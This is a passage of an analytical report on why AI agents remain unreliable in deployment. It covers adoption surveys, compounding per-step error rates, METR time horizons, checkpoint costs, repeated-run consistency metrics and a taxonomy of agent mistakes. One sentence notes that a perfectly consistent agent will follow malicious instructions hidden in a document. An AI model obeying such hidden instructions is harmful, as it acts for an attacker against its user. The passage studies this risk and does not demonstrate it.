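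Cleanlab's claim that "reliability is the weakest link" needs the most caution. It is based on the finding that fewer than one in three teams were satisfied with their products for monitoring and restricting agents. A team can be unhappy with its monitoring software while its agent works well. Cleanlab also reports that only 5% of leaders considered accurate tool calling (choosing and using software tools correctly) a top challenge, and takes this as a sign that most agents are still primitive. It could equally mean that agents usually call the right tool, or that these teams gave their agents few tools.

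### The case for other barriers

Poor data is plausibly the real cause of many apparent agent failures. If an insurer's database still lists a patient's old policy, an agent preparing a request for approval will conclude that she isn't covered. The error is in the record, not the model's reasoning, so a more reliable model would reach the same wrong conclusion more consistently. Data problems ranked near the top in the surveys by Confluent and Anthropic. In an earlier survey by Informatica, another seller of data software, more than four in ten respondents named data quality and readiness as the biggest obstacle to getting AI projects into production, according to ITPro's *Half of agentic AI projects are still stuck at the pilot stage*. However, 43% of Informatica's respondents also named a lack of technical maturity, and the survey covered AI projects in general.

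Older software is an obstacle more independent of reliability, because even an agent that never makes mistakes is useless if it cannot log in to the clinic's records system. Camunda found that large organisations manage an average of 50 "endpoints" (the people, systems and devices that a process has to connect), and that the number grows by 14% a year. In the same survey, 54% said that older systems that are difficult to connect to make their processes complex, and about half said their agents work in isolation from the rest of the business process. Limited integration could therefore explain some of the short runs in the MAP study, since an agent that can reach only one database may finish in four steps because it can do nothing else.

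Skills and organisation may matter more than either. The best evidence is a measure of adoption that does not depend on respondents' opinions about barriers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Small and large companies can buy the same models, so if model errors were the only barrier, better models should have helped both. Larger companies have more money and specialised staff to connect agents to their systems, write tests and train employees. They also have more business functions, and scaling agents in any one of them is enough to count, which probably explains part of the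 gap. It is less likely to explain why the share rose by 13 points at larger companies and did not rise at smaller ones.

In the same report, Tara Balakrishnan of McKinsey argues that the limiting factor is increasingly an organisation's "ability to absorb change". Nearly three quarters of the respondents whose organisations gained most from AI had fundamentally redesigned how they work because of it, compared with one quarter of the others. It is unclear whether redesign led to the gains, since a company might redesign its work only after an agent has proved dependable. Some of the missing skills are also needed because agents are unreliable. A clinic would need fewer people who can write tests and diagnose failures if its agent never failed.

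Companies may also hold back because agents do not earn enough to justify expanding them. Of the people Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed, 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, the same share as a year before. If an agent saves each nurse ten minutes a day and the clinic has no use for those minutes, making the agent perfectly reliable would not improve the clinic's finances much. Anthropic reports that 80% of organisations already see measurable returns from agents. The two figures measure different things, because a project can save money but not enough to show up in company profits. Weak returns were also a fairly uncommon answer when surveys listed them. A third of Dynatrace's respondents named the lack of a clear business case, and 42% of Camunda's questioned the use of agents where they add no value.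 In the McKinsey survey, running costs limited the use of agents at only about one in ten organisations. Unreliability also contributes to weak returns, because the time nurses spend checking an agent's work reduces what the agent saves.

Apart from reliability, legal responsibility best explains why people keep checking an agent's output. A hospital or bank is responsible for a decision whether an employee or an agent made it, and if a contract or regulation requires a person to approve each one, that person has to stay even if the agent is always right. About two thirds of respondents in both Camunda's and Confluent's surveys were concerned about compliance. In Cleanlab's survey, 42% of companies in regulated industries planned to add features such as approvals and review controls, compared with 16% of other companies. The survey had only 95 respondents, so the size of the gap is uncertain,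 but its direction is what one would expect if rules as well as errors lead companies to add review. But McKinsey's respondents named regulatory uncertainty much less often than security and risk. Liability also becomes less of a concern as errors become rarer, at least where the law permits an agent to decide.

### How much of this is reliability under another name?

Dynatrace's more detailed question about technical barriers shows how much the categories overlap. The most common barrier, at 45%, was a limited ability to set clear rules for when an agent can act alone and when it needs a person's approval. Another 41% cited limited visibility into how agents make or carry out decisions, and 39% had difficulty detecting or diagnosing unexpected behaviour. A manager would probably class all three as governance or monitoring problems, but rules about approval are so urgently needed largely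 because agents sometimes do things that nobody intended. If a clinic's agent misreads one policy in 50 and nobody can find out which step went wrong, the developer may correctly report a reliability problem and the compliance officer a governance problem. Alois Reitbauer, Dynatrace's chief technology strategist, told the press that companies hesitate because they need confidence that autonomous systems "will behave reliably", although his company's survey had not included that in its list of barriers.

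Some governance and security problems have causes other than unreliability. Companies keep records of what ordinary accounting software does, even though it gives the same result every time, because auditors ask for them. An agent that follows instructions with perfect consistency will also follow malicious ones hidden in a document if it cannot tell them from its user's. Privacy rules can forbid a company from sending patient records to an outside model, however accurate the model is. Conversely, an outdated record or a badly connected database can make a sound model look unreliable. Nobody can calculate the net effect from these surveys, because none of them asked whether a company would remove its restrictions if the agent stopped making mistakes.

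For organisations as a whole, the evidence best supports treating reliability as one of several barriers of similar weight. Confluent's survey is the most useful here because it listed model reliability alongside the main rival barriers, and all four answers fell within four points of each other. LangChain and MAP give moderate support to the claim that reliability is the main technical barrier for builders. They asked different questions and got similar answers, but both relied on volunteers from the technology industry and measured a category broader than reliability. The surveys don't show that reliability is the main barrier to adoption overall, unless many of the security and governance answers are counted as reliability.

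Reliability is a more convincing explanation for why companies keep deployed agents on short, reviewed tasks than for why companies don't adopt agents at all. Integration problems or a lack of skills can prevent a clinic from introducing an agent, but a nurse reads every form the agent fills in because of legal responsibility and the risk of error.

Software developers, who can mostly choose how they use agents, show the same difference between using them and relying on them. In 2025, 66% of respondents to Stack Overflow's survey named AI answers that are "almost right, but not quite" as their top frustration, according to Shein (2025) in *Stack Overflow*. Daily use of agents at work still rose from 14% in that survey to 37% in a smaller poll in April 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), although the two samples may differ. The company's full 2026 survey drew 30,903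 valid responses between June and August. Almost half said they trust AI when they can easily verify its work, and only 6.6% would trust it with important decisions, according to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026). The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, and the questions were about AI in general, not agents specifically. Still, the answers suggest that doubts about accuracy now affect what developers let an agent do unchecked more than whether they use one.

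## Why do small error rates matter so much in long tasks?

An error rate that is harmless in a short task can ruin a long one, because every additional step is another chance to fail. Let q be the per-step error rate, the probability that a single step introduces an error that spoils the result if nobody corrects it. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, a task of n steps succeeds only when no step introduces such an error, which happens with probability (1 − q)^n.

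| Per-step error rate | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which half of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0% | about 14 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

The 37% appears twice because success depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors, n × q, which is one in both cells. A tenfold drop in the error rate therefore allows tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

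Suppose the agent that reads a patient's records for an insurance request takes 40 steps and has a per-step error rate of 1%. About 67% of its drafts will be sound, and a nurse will have to find the mistake in the rest. With ten steps, 90% would be sound, and with four steps, 96%. Two thirds of the deployed agents in the MAP survey take at most ten steps before user input. If real agents roughly fit the formula, teams have a good reason to keep runs short. Few teams can measure q directly, but researchers have measured how success falls as tasks get longer.

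### Measuring task length in human time

The best-known measurements are the time horizons reported by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its 80% time horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. To measure task length, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs an agent about six times on each task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for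 two hours.

Horizons have grown so fast that METR has had trouble measuring them. In February 2026, it estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). To measure a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and it had few that were hard enough. METR (2026) had already enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. In May 2026, it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus gives that model's 50% horizon as 16 hours, and in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives its 80% horizon as about four hours.

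METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report in The Information, says GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is third-hand and presumably refers to 50% success. METR's update also covered work that calls for judgment, where results were weaker. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

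The task lengths are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time hardly changed, so METR's data are better evidence of how fast agents improve than of what they can do today.

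Marcus objects that a 50% bar does not address reliable performance. His objection is fair as a warning to anyone who would delegate a 16-hour task because of a 16-hour horizon. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but it does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A clinic that needs 99% success therefore has to extrapolate from the measured horizons, and its estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

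### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute that a task would take a human, however much of the task it has already completed. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is the same curve as (1 − q)^n, where n is now the number of minutes instead of steps.

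If T50 is the 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, the probability of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T50). Setting this equal to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) × T50, or about 0.32 × T50. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of T50, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99%) shortens the horizon about tenfold. On this model, an agent with a T50 of 16 hours would achieve 99% success only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes, and 99.9% only on tasks of up to about 80 seconds.

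Ord also estimated that agents would reach a 99% success rate on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%, if time horizons double every seven months, as they did in METR's first data. If they doubled every four months, the gap would be about two years (own arithmetic).

The constant-rate model fitted the early data fairly well. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the 0.32 expected under a constant rate, given the noise. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), reported that across AI models, 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant rate would make them about three times shorter.

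Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, departs much further from the prediction. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, which AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, rounds to 4 hours 50 minutes. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, but METR estimated it at 27 minutes.

On METR's curve, the agent completes 80% of 27-minute tasks and half of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes. No constant failure rate per minute of task length fits both figures. A rate that fits the longer tasks would mean the agent fails on only 6% of 27-minute tasks, rather than 20%. A rate that fits the 27-minute tasks would mean it completes only 9% of the longer ones, rather than half.

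The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks hardly become more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Because success barely changes with length in that range, which includes 27 minutes, a small error in the success rate shifts the 80% horizon a long way.

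Extrapolating to higher reliability is even more uncertain. METR's fitted curve has the form 1/(1 + (t/T50)^β), where β controls how steeply success falls as task length t increases. The two horizons for Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58. The curve would then put the 99% horizon at about 7 seconds, while a constant failure rate would put it at about 4 minutes (own arithmetic). Both numbers are extrapolations, and METR has too few very short tasks to test them.

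### Do agents get safer as they go, or are some tasks just harder?

The gap may exist because most failures happen early, perhaps because the agent misunderstands the request, and an agent that gets through the first few minutes is likely to finish. Ord himself came to favour a declining failure rate, writing in February 2026 that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*).

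The same curve can arise without any decline in the failure rate if some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Ord noted this in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose Opus 4.5 has a half-life of 21 minutes on 30% of tasks and ten hours on the other 70%, with a constant failure rate in each group. It would then complete 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, which matches METR's figures (own arithmetic).

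A clinic should respond differently to each explanation. If risk is concentrated at the start of a task, a nurse should check the agent's first few steps. If it is concentrated in certain requests, as with agent B, she should handle those requests herself and let the agent handle the others without review.

METR's repeated runs show that an agent's reliability varies greatly from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, its GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks are close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, which was about 2 hours 17 minutes. If the agent were equally likely to fail on each of these tasks, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only 3% to 7% of the time (own arithmetic), not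 about two thirds of the time.

Zhao used such repeated runs to test whether risk also declines within a task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, two separate runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of an equally demanding two-hour task, because the agent could fail at any point in two hours of work either way. If risk falls during a task, the single long run should succeed more often, because its second hour is safer than its first. Zhao did not find this pattern in METR's data for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, pairs of short runs did better, as they would if risk rose during a task.

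This is good evidence that METR's curve alone cannot establish a declining failure rate, but much weaker evidence that the rate rises. In the newer data, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human attempts. The comparison also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, but the difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a person needs. Zhao, a student in Shenzhen, says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding and that he checked the results himself.

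Data from real work also point to differences between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. In October 2026 they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the probability of success, so 46% would have fallen to about 21%. The kind of work made a larger difference than the length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

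Agents are still highly reliable at real work only on short tasks. Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, far below the task lengths METR has recently reported for 80% success. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the difference comes from how each source measures task length. METR's contractors start with no knowledge of the project, and Naam notes that a specialist may do the same task up to ten times faster. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of them are "punishing", so one mistake seldom ruins the attempt. A clinic's requests are often punishing, since a single wrong policy number can void the form.

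### Repairs and clusters of errors

The formula (1 − q)^n also assumes that nobody corrects errors, but agents often correct their own. An agent that writes a faulty program may run it, read the error message and fix the fault. If it repairs 90% of its errors, its effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps successfully rises from 37% to 90%.

Kwa and colleagues read a few dozen failed runs each from GPT-4 and a later model, and found that the later model was much better at adapting to its mistakes, while GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed. Agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback. An agent can see when a program crashes, but if an insurer's database returns the wrong patient's policy, the result has the same format as the right one and gives the agent no reason to check it.

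People may be better than agents at recovering from mistakes. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. If they failed at a constant rate over time, they would complete only about 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, which are eight times as long (own arithmetic), but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that they may have corrected earlier failures. He also points out that mixing people of different ability would produce the same slow decline in success, so the comparison doesn't settle whether agents are worse at recovery.

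Errors can also cluster. If an agent averages a 1% error rate per step over 100-step tasks, but half of its runs are perfect and the other half have a 2% rate, it completes 57% of its tasks. It would complete 37% if every run had the 1% rate. The difference arises because more of the errors fall in runs that would have failed anyway. If the error rate climbs within each run, however, short tests will overstate the agent's reliability on long tasks. An agent whose error rate starts at 0.1% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points every ten steps will pass 99% of ten-step tests but complete only 58% of 100-step tasks (own arithmetic).

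*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gives a reason to expect error rates to climb during a long task. They gave language models a synthetic task that supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the models only had to carry out a long series of simple operations. Accuracy per step fell as the series went on, partly because models made more errors when their earlier errors were still in the text they were working from. Larger models also showed this effect, but models that reason before they answer largely avoided it. The experiment isolates one cause of failure well, but the models did not receive tool results that might expose an error, as a working agent does.

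A system that checks every step can keep errors from accumulating. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a system without error correction would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million per move to have an even chance of finishing. The researchers divided the work into single moves, had a language model propose each move several times, and took a vote. Their system completed the puzzle without an error, even under the simple rule that the first proposal to receive three votes wins.

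Voting works well because independent errors rarely coincide. If a single proposal is wrong 0.1% of the time, a wrong move can win only by collecting three votes before the right one does. The chance of that is at most about one in 100 million, which leaves roughly a 1% chance of any error in the whole puzzle (own arithmetic). But if the model tends to misread a particular position and gets it wrong 60% of the time, the vote will choose the wrong move there 68% of the time. A few moves needed many more votes than the rest. The researchers took this as a sign of such correlated errors and reduced the problem by discarding suspicious answers before the vote.

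The experiment shows that a fallible model can complete a million consecutive steps, but the puzzle suits the method unusually well because every position has one correct next move and the researchers knew in advance how to divide the work. Ten drafts of a covering letter may all be different and acceptable, so a vote cannot pick the right one. The drafts may also all repeat an outdated policy number if it is in the clinic's records.

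### How far apart should checkpoints be?

Most work therefore needs a different kind of check, such as a test or a person's review, and each check costs something. The following calculation is our own illustration, not a published result. Suppose that an agent works in segments of k steps, with a checkpoint after each. The review costs as much as R steps of the agent's work and catches every error, and a segment that contains an error goes back to its start. A segment passes with probability (1 − q)^k, so it takes 1/(1 − q)^k attempts on average, and each attempt costs k + R. The cost per accepted step is therefore

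(k + R) / (k(1 − q)^k).

With R = 5, the costs are as follows.

| Steps between reviews | Segments that pass, q = 2% | Cost per accepted step, q = 2% | Cost per accepted step, q = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 90% | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 13 | 77% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 60% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 36% | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 13% | 7.9 | 1.3 |

A team that reviews every step spends most of its effort reviewing. If it reviews only every 100 steps, at an error rate of 2% per step, it throws away seven out of eight attempts. Total work is lowest when the team reviews about every 13 steps, and a 1,000-step task then takes as much work as 1,800 steps. Without checkpoints, the agent would complete such a task about twice in a billion attempts.

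Cutting the error rate tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%, makes the best segment length only 3.5 times as long, raising it from about 13 steps to about 47. Without checkpoints, the same improvement would allow tasks ten times as long. The best length grows more slowly because longer segments reduce the review effort per step but increase the amount of repeated work. If k is the segment length, R is the effort of one review and q is the error rate per step, then review effort per step is R/k and repeated work per step is roughly q × k. The two are equal when k is the square root of R/q, and the exact optimum is a little shorter. If this is a fair picture of where a team's effort goes, people will keep reviewing fairly short stretches of work even after agents improve a great deal.

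Shortening reviews saves as much work as reducing errors by the same factor. If an automatic test cuts the work of a review from the equivalent of 5 steps to half a step, and the error rate stays at 2%, the best segment length falls to about five steps. The total work per accepted step then falls to 1.2 steps, the same as after a tenfold fall in errors. A test suite that runs in seconds can therefore help a team as much as a much better model.

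Human reviewers miss some errors, although the calculation assumes they catch them all. When they miss one, the agent builds the next segment on top of it. The calculation also assumes that a bad segment can be repeated. Nobody can take back a form once the agent has sent it to the insurer, so a checkpoint has to come before any such action, however few steps the agent has taken.

Teams also have to choose k without knowing q, since most of those that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark for estimating it. Suppose a clinic can't tell whether its agent's error rate is 2% or 0.2%. If the true rate is 0.2%, reviewing every 13 steps costs 1.4 per accepted step, compared with 1.2 for reviewing every 47. If the true rate is 2%, reviewing every 47 steps costs 2.9, compared with 1.8 for reviewing every 13. Reviewing too often costs the clinic much less than reviewing too seldom, so a team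 that hasn't measured its agent's errors has good reason to keep the segments short.

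## Have agents become more reliable as models have improved?

Agents complete far more test tasks than they did in 2024, but they are only slightly more consistent from one run to the next. So a team that reviews short segments because it can't tell good results from bad ones gains less from a new model than the rise in average success suggests.

τ-bench measured this inconsistency in 2024. A language model plays the customer, the agent looks up and changes records, and a program then compares the database with its correct final state. An agent running on GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks. On the shop tasks, even the best agents had less than a one-in-four chance of completing a task in all eight attempts. A successor, τ²-bench, gives the simulated customer tools as well, so the agent must also guide the customer's actions.

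### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have since rerun τ-bench on newer models as part of the broadest study of agent reliability so far. The first version appeared in February 2026 with 14 models, and the final version covers 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They range from early 2024 models to 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that must search the web, read files and run code.

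The researchers ran every task five times under identical conditions. They also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, made some tool calls fail, and changed data formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. From these runs they computed twelve metrics, each between 0 and 1.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
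| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average variation in cost, time and calls (standard deviation divided by mean) |
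| Robustness | Faults, environment, wording (three metrics) | Success rate under the changed conditions divided by the ordinary rate, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
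| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, counting only tasks with violations |

Suppose a clinic's agent checks coverage and then reads the doctor's notes on Monday, but reverses the order on Tuesday. The agent is perfectly consistent in its mix of actions but not in their order. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score for predictability.

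### How much reliability has risen

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy (average success). The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Princeton publishes the scores on web pages including *Provider* for Google's models, and *Agent* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* for OpenAI's. The table compares each company's older and newer models.

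| Benchmark | Models | Accuracy | Reliability | Consistency | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | 59% → 81% | 0.72 → 0.86 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.60 → 0.82 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 72% → 82% | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.83 |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 | 60% → 80% | 0.81 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.69 → 0.84 |
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | 47% → 79% | 0.74 → 0.84 | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0.64 → 0.80 |
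| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 53% → 76% | 0.78 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.71 → 0.78 |

Consistency rose by only 0.03 to 0.07 in these comparisons. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistency, lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was much less accurate. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can solve a task in more ways. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

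Most models coped well with failing tools, but that test was mild. The researchers' software made 20% of tool calls fail, but in the published pseudocode it retries each failed call up to three times before the agent receives an error. Only about 2% of calls would leave the agent with a fault to handle (own calculation). Rewording the tasks caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run an entirely different search.

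The newest models broke fewer rules. When agents did break one on τ-bench, the most common mistake was a wrong charge or refund.

### Can the scores support the conclusion?

Accuracy and reliability are measured on different scales, so a steeper line for accuracy on a chart does not by itself show that reliability lags. Even weak agents score well on reliability, because an agent that nearly always fails does so consistently, and a fault can't lower its success rate much. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds only 17% of the time but scores 0.69 for reliability, while the most reliable agent scores 0.87.

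It is fairer to compare how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score was closed for accuracy and for reliability. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 failed about half as often as GPT-5.2, and its reliability score was about 40% closer to 1, so reliability improved almost as much as accuracy. On GAIA, reliability clearly lagged accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its reliability score was only about a fifth closer to 1 (own arithmetic). The τ-bench figures are imprecise because each of the 26 tasks accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy.

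Part of the rise in reliability reflects higher accuracy. The Brier score depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that claims 100% confidence on every task gets a Brier score equal to its success rate, so it looks more predictable as it succeeds more often, even if it cannot predict which tasks it will fail. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on τ-bench, the same as it would have scored by claiming 80% confidence on every task (own arithmetic). The small gains in consistency are therefore more informative than the Brier scores.

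The researchers also found that on τ-bench, setting aside the tasks an agent was least sure about generally improved accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied the same metrics to CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and found that agents were far too unsure of themselves and poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Their confidence tracked how many error messages they had seen, but that number was unrelated to success. A clinic therefore can't rely on an agent to identify the requests that need a nurse.

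Rabanser and colleagues corrected one metric after publication. Their first formula for outcome consistency gave 0 to any task with mixed results, even four successes in five, where the corrected formula gives 0.36. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version, reports outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, figures that predate the correction. In the final version, the averages over both benchmarks lie between 0.55 and 0.87. The corrected formula somewhat overstates consistency when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it will score 0.2 on average (own arithmetic).

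An unnamed reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, objected to the equal weights because a bank cares far more about harmful errors than about varying costs. The reviewer also asked whether some of the metrics overlap, and pointed out that a model of unknown reliability rates the severity of errors. These objections apply more to the overall score than to the finding that agents often get different results on the same task.

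The researchers argue that reliability still needs separate attention. An agent that never failed would automatically be consistent, but no current agent is close to that point, and until one is, two agents with equal accuracy can differ as much as agents A and B. The researchers also accept that consistency is undesirable in some work, such as brainstorming.

### Repeated runs on other work

Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports a test of 18 models on routine business tasks. The benchmark is Toloka's own, and the company sells data and testing services to AI developers. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass^5, at 52%, followed by a group of GPT and Claude models in the high 40s. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 36%, and most of the remaining models were in the teens or below.

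Toloka's results suggest that most of GPT-5.5's failures fall on tasks that it can rarely or never do, which makes it more like agent B than agent A. Even on the most generous scoring, it reached only about 60%. If it had succeeded 60% of the time on every task, its pass^5 would have been only about 8% (own arithmetic). This pattern is more useful to a deployer than Toloka's description of the best agent as roughly a coin flip.

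*DMAIC-Bench* covers some later models, and some of its results show a similar pattern. In one of its three groups of tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three attempts at every task it solved at least once. In another group, 11 of the 13 agents did not solve any task on all three attempts, and the best agent solved only about one task in nine all three times. Those failures recurred across attempts, so retrying would seldom have helped.

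Comparisons of reliability between older and newer models are still uncommon. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran 500 tasks ten times each, criticises other studies for too often reporting average success rates from a single run. One run is not enough to calculate pass^k or to tell whether a small lead over last year's model is luck.

### What agents get wrong in office work

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examines the kinds of mistakes agents make when they have to finish a job alone. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells training data and simulated workplaces to AI developers. They built a fictional online retailer of computer parts, with records of customers, products, orders and support tickets, and had people with customer support experience write 150 tasks. The tasks ranged from single lookups, such as counting the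 refunds in July, to problems that needed several, such as working out why the parts in an order were incompatible and suggesting the cheapest fix.

In December 2025, the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro came next, and the other models were more than ten percentage points behind. Ritchie and colleagues sorted the failures into five levels:

- **Tool use:** GPT-4o had to find high-priority tickets but entered "high" as the ticket's status.
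- **Planning:** Two weaker models searched for orders with a product's name in the field for its ID, instead of looking up the ID first.
- **Adaptability:** Three models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled "VortexLabs". They got no results and told the customer that the shop did not stock those graphics cards.
- **Groundedness:** Kimi K2 Turbo had instructions giving the date as September 2025, but it searched for orders from August 2024 and presented them as orders from 2025.
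- **Common sense:** GPT-5 had to find tickets that belonged under "returns". It passed over one from a father who wanted a refund after a package that his son had ordered "showed up".

Weaker models failed mostly at the first two levels and stronger ones at the last two. Reviewers are less likely to notice the later kinds of mistake. If an agent puts a product name in an ID field, it gets an error or an empty list, but a report on the wrong year's orders looks like a correct one. The levels are not a strict hierarchy, since strong models also made basic mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, invented a customer's email address before correcting itself.

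Ritchie and colleagues argue that these failures help explain why the deployed agents in the MAP study run for so few steps. The failures are only indirect evidence for this. Teams choose work that their agents can do, so an agent that fails 40% of a difficult test may fail much less often at its own job. The failure rate also measures capability rather than reliability, because it does not show whether an agent would fail the same tasks again. Some tasks were also ambiguous. When one customer wrote that the name on her account "should be set to Sarah Kim", GPT-5 took this as a request to change it, but a human employee might have asked her what she meant.

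### Why a better model can break a working agent

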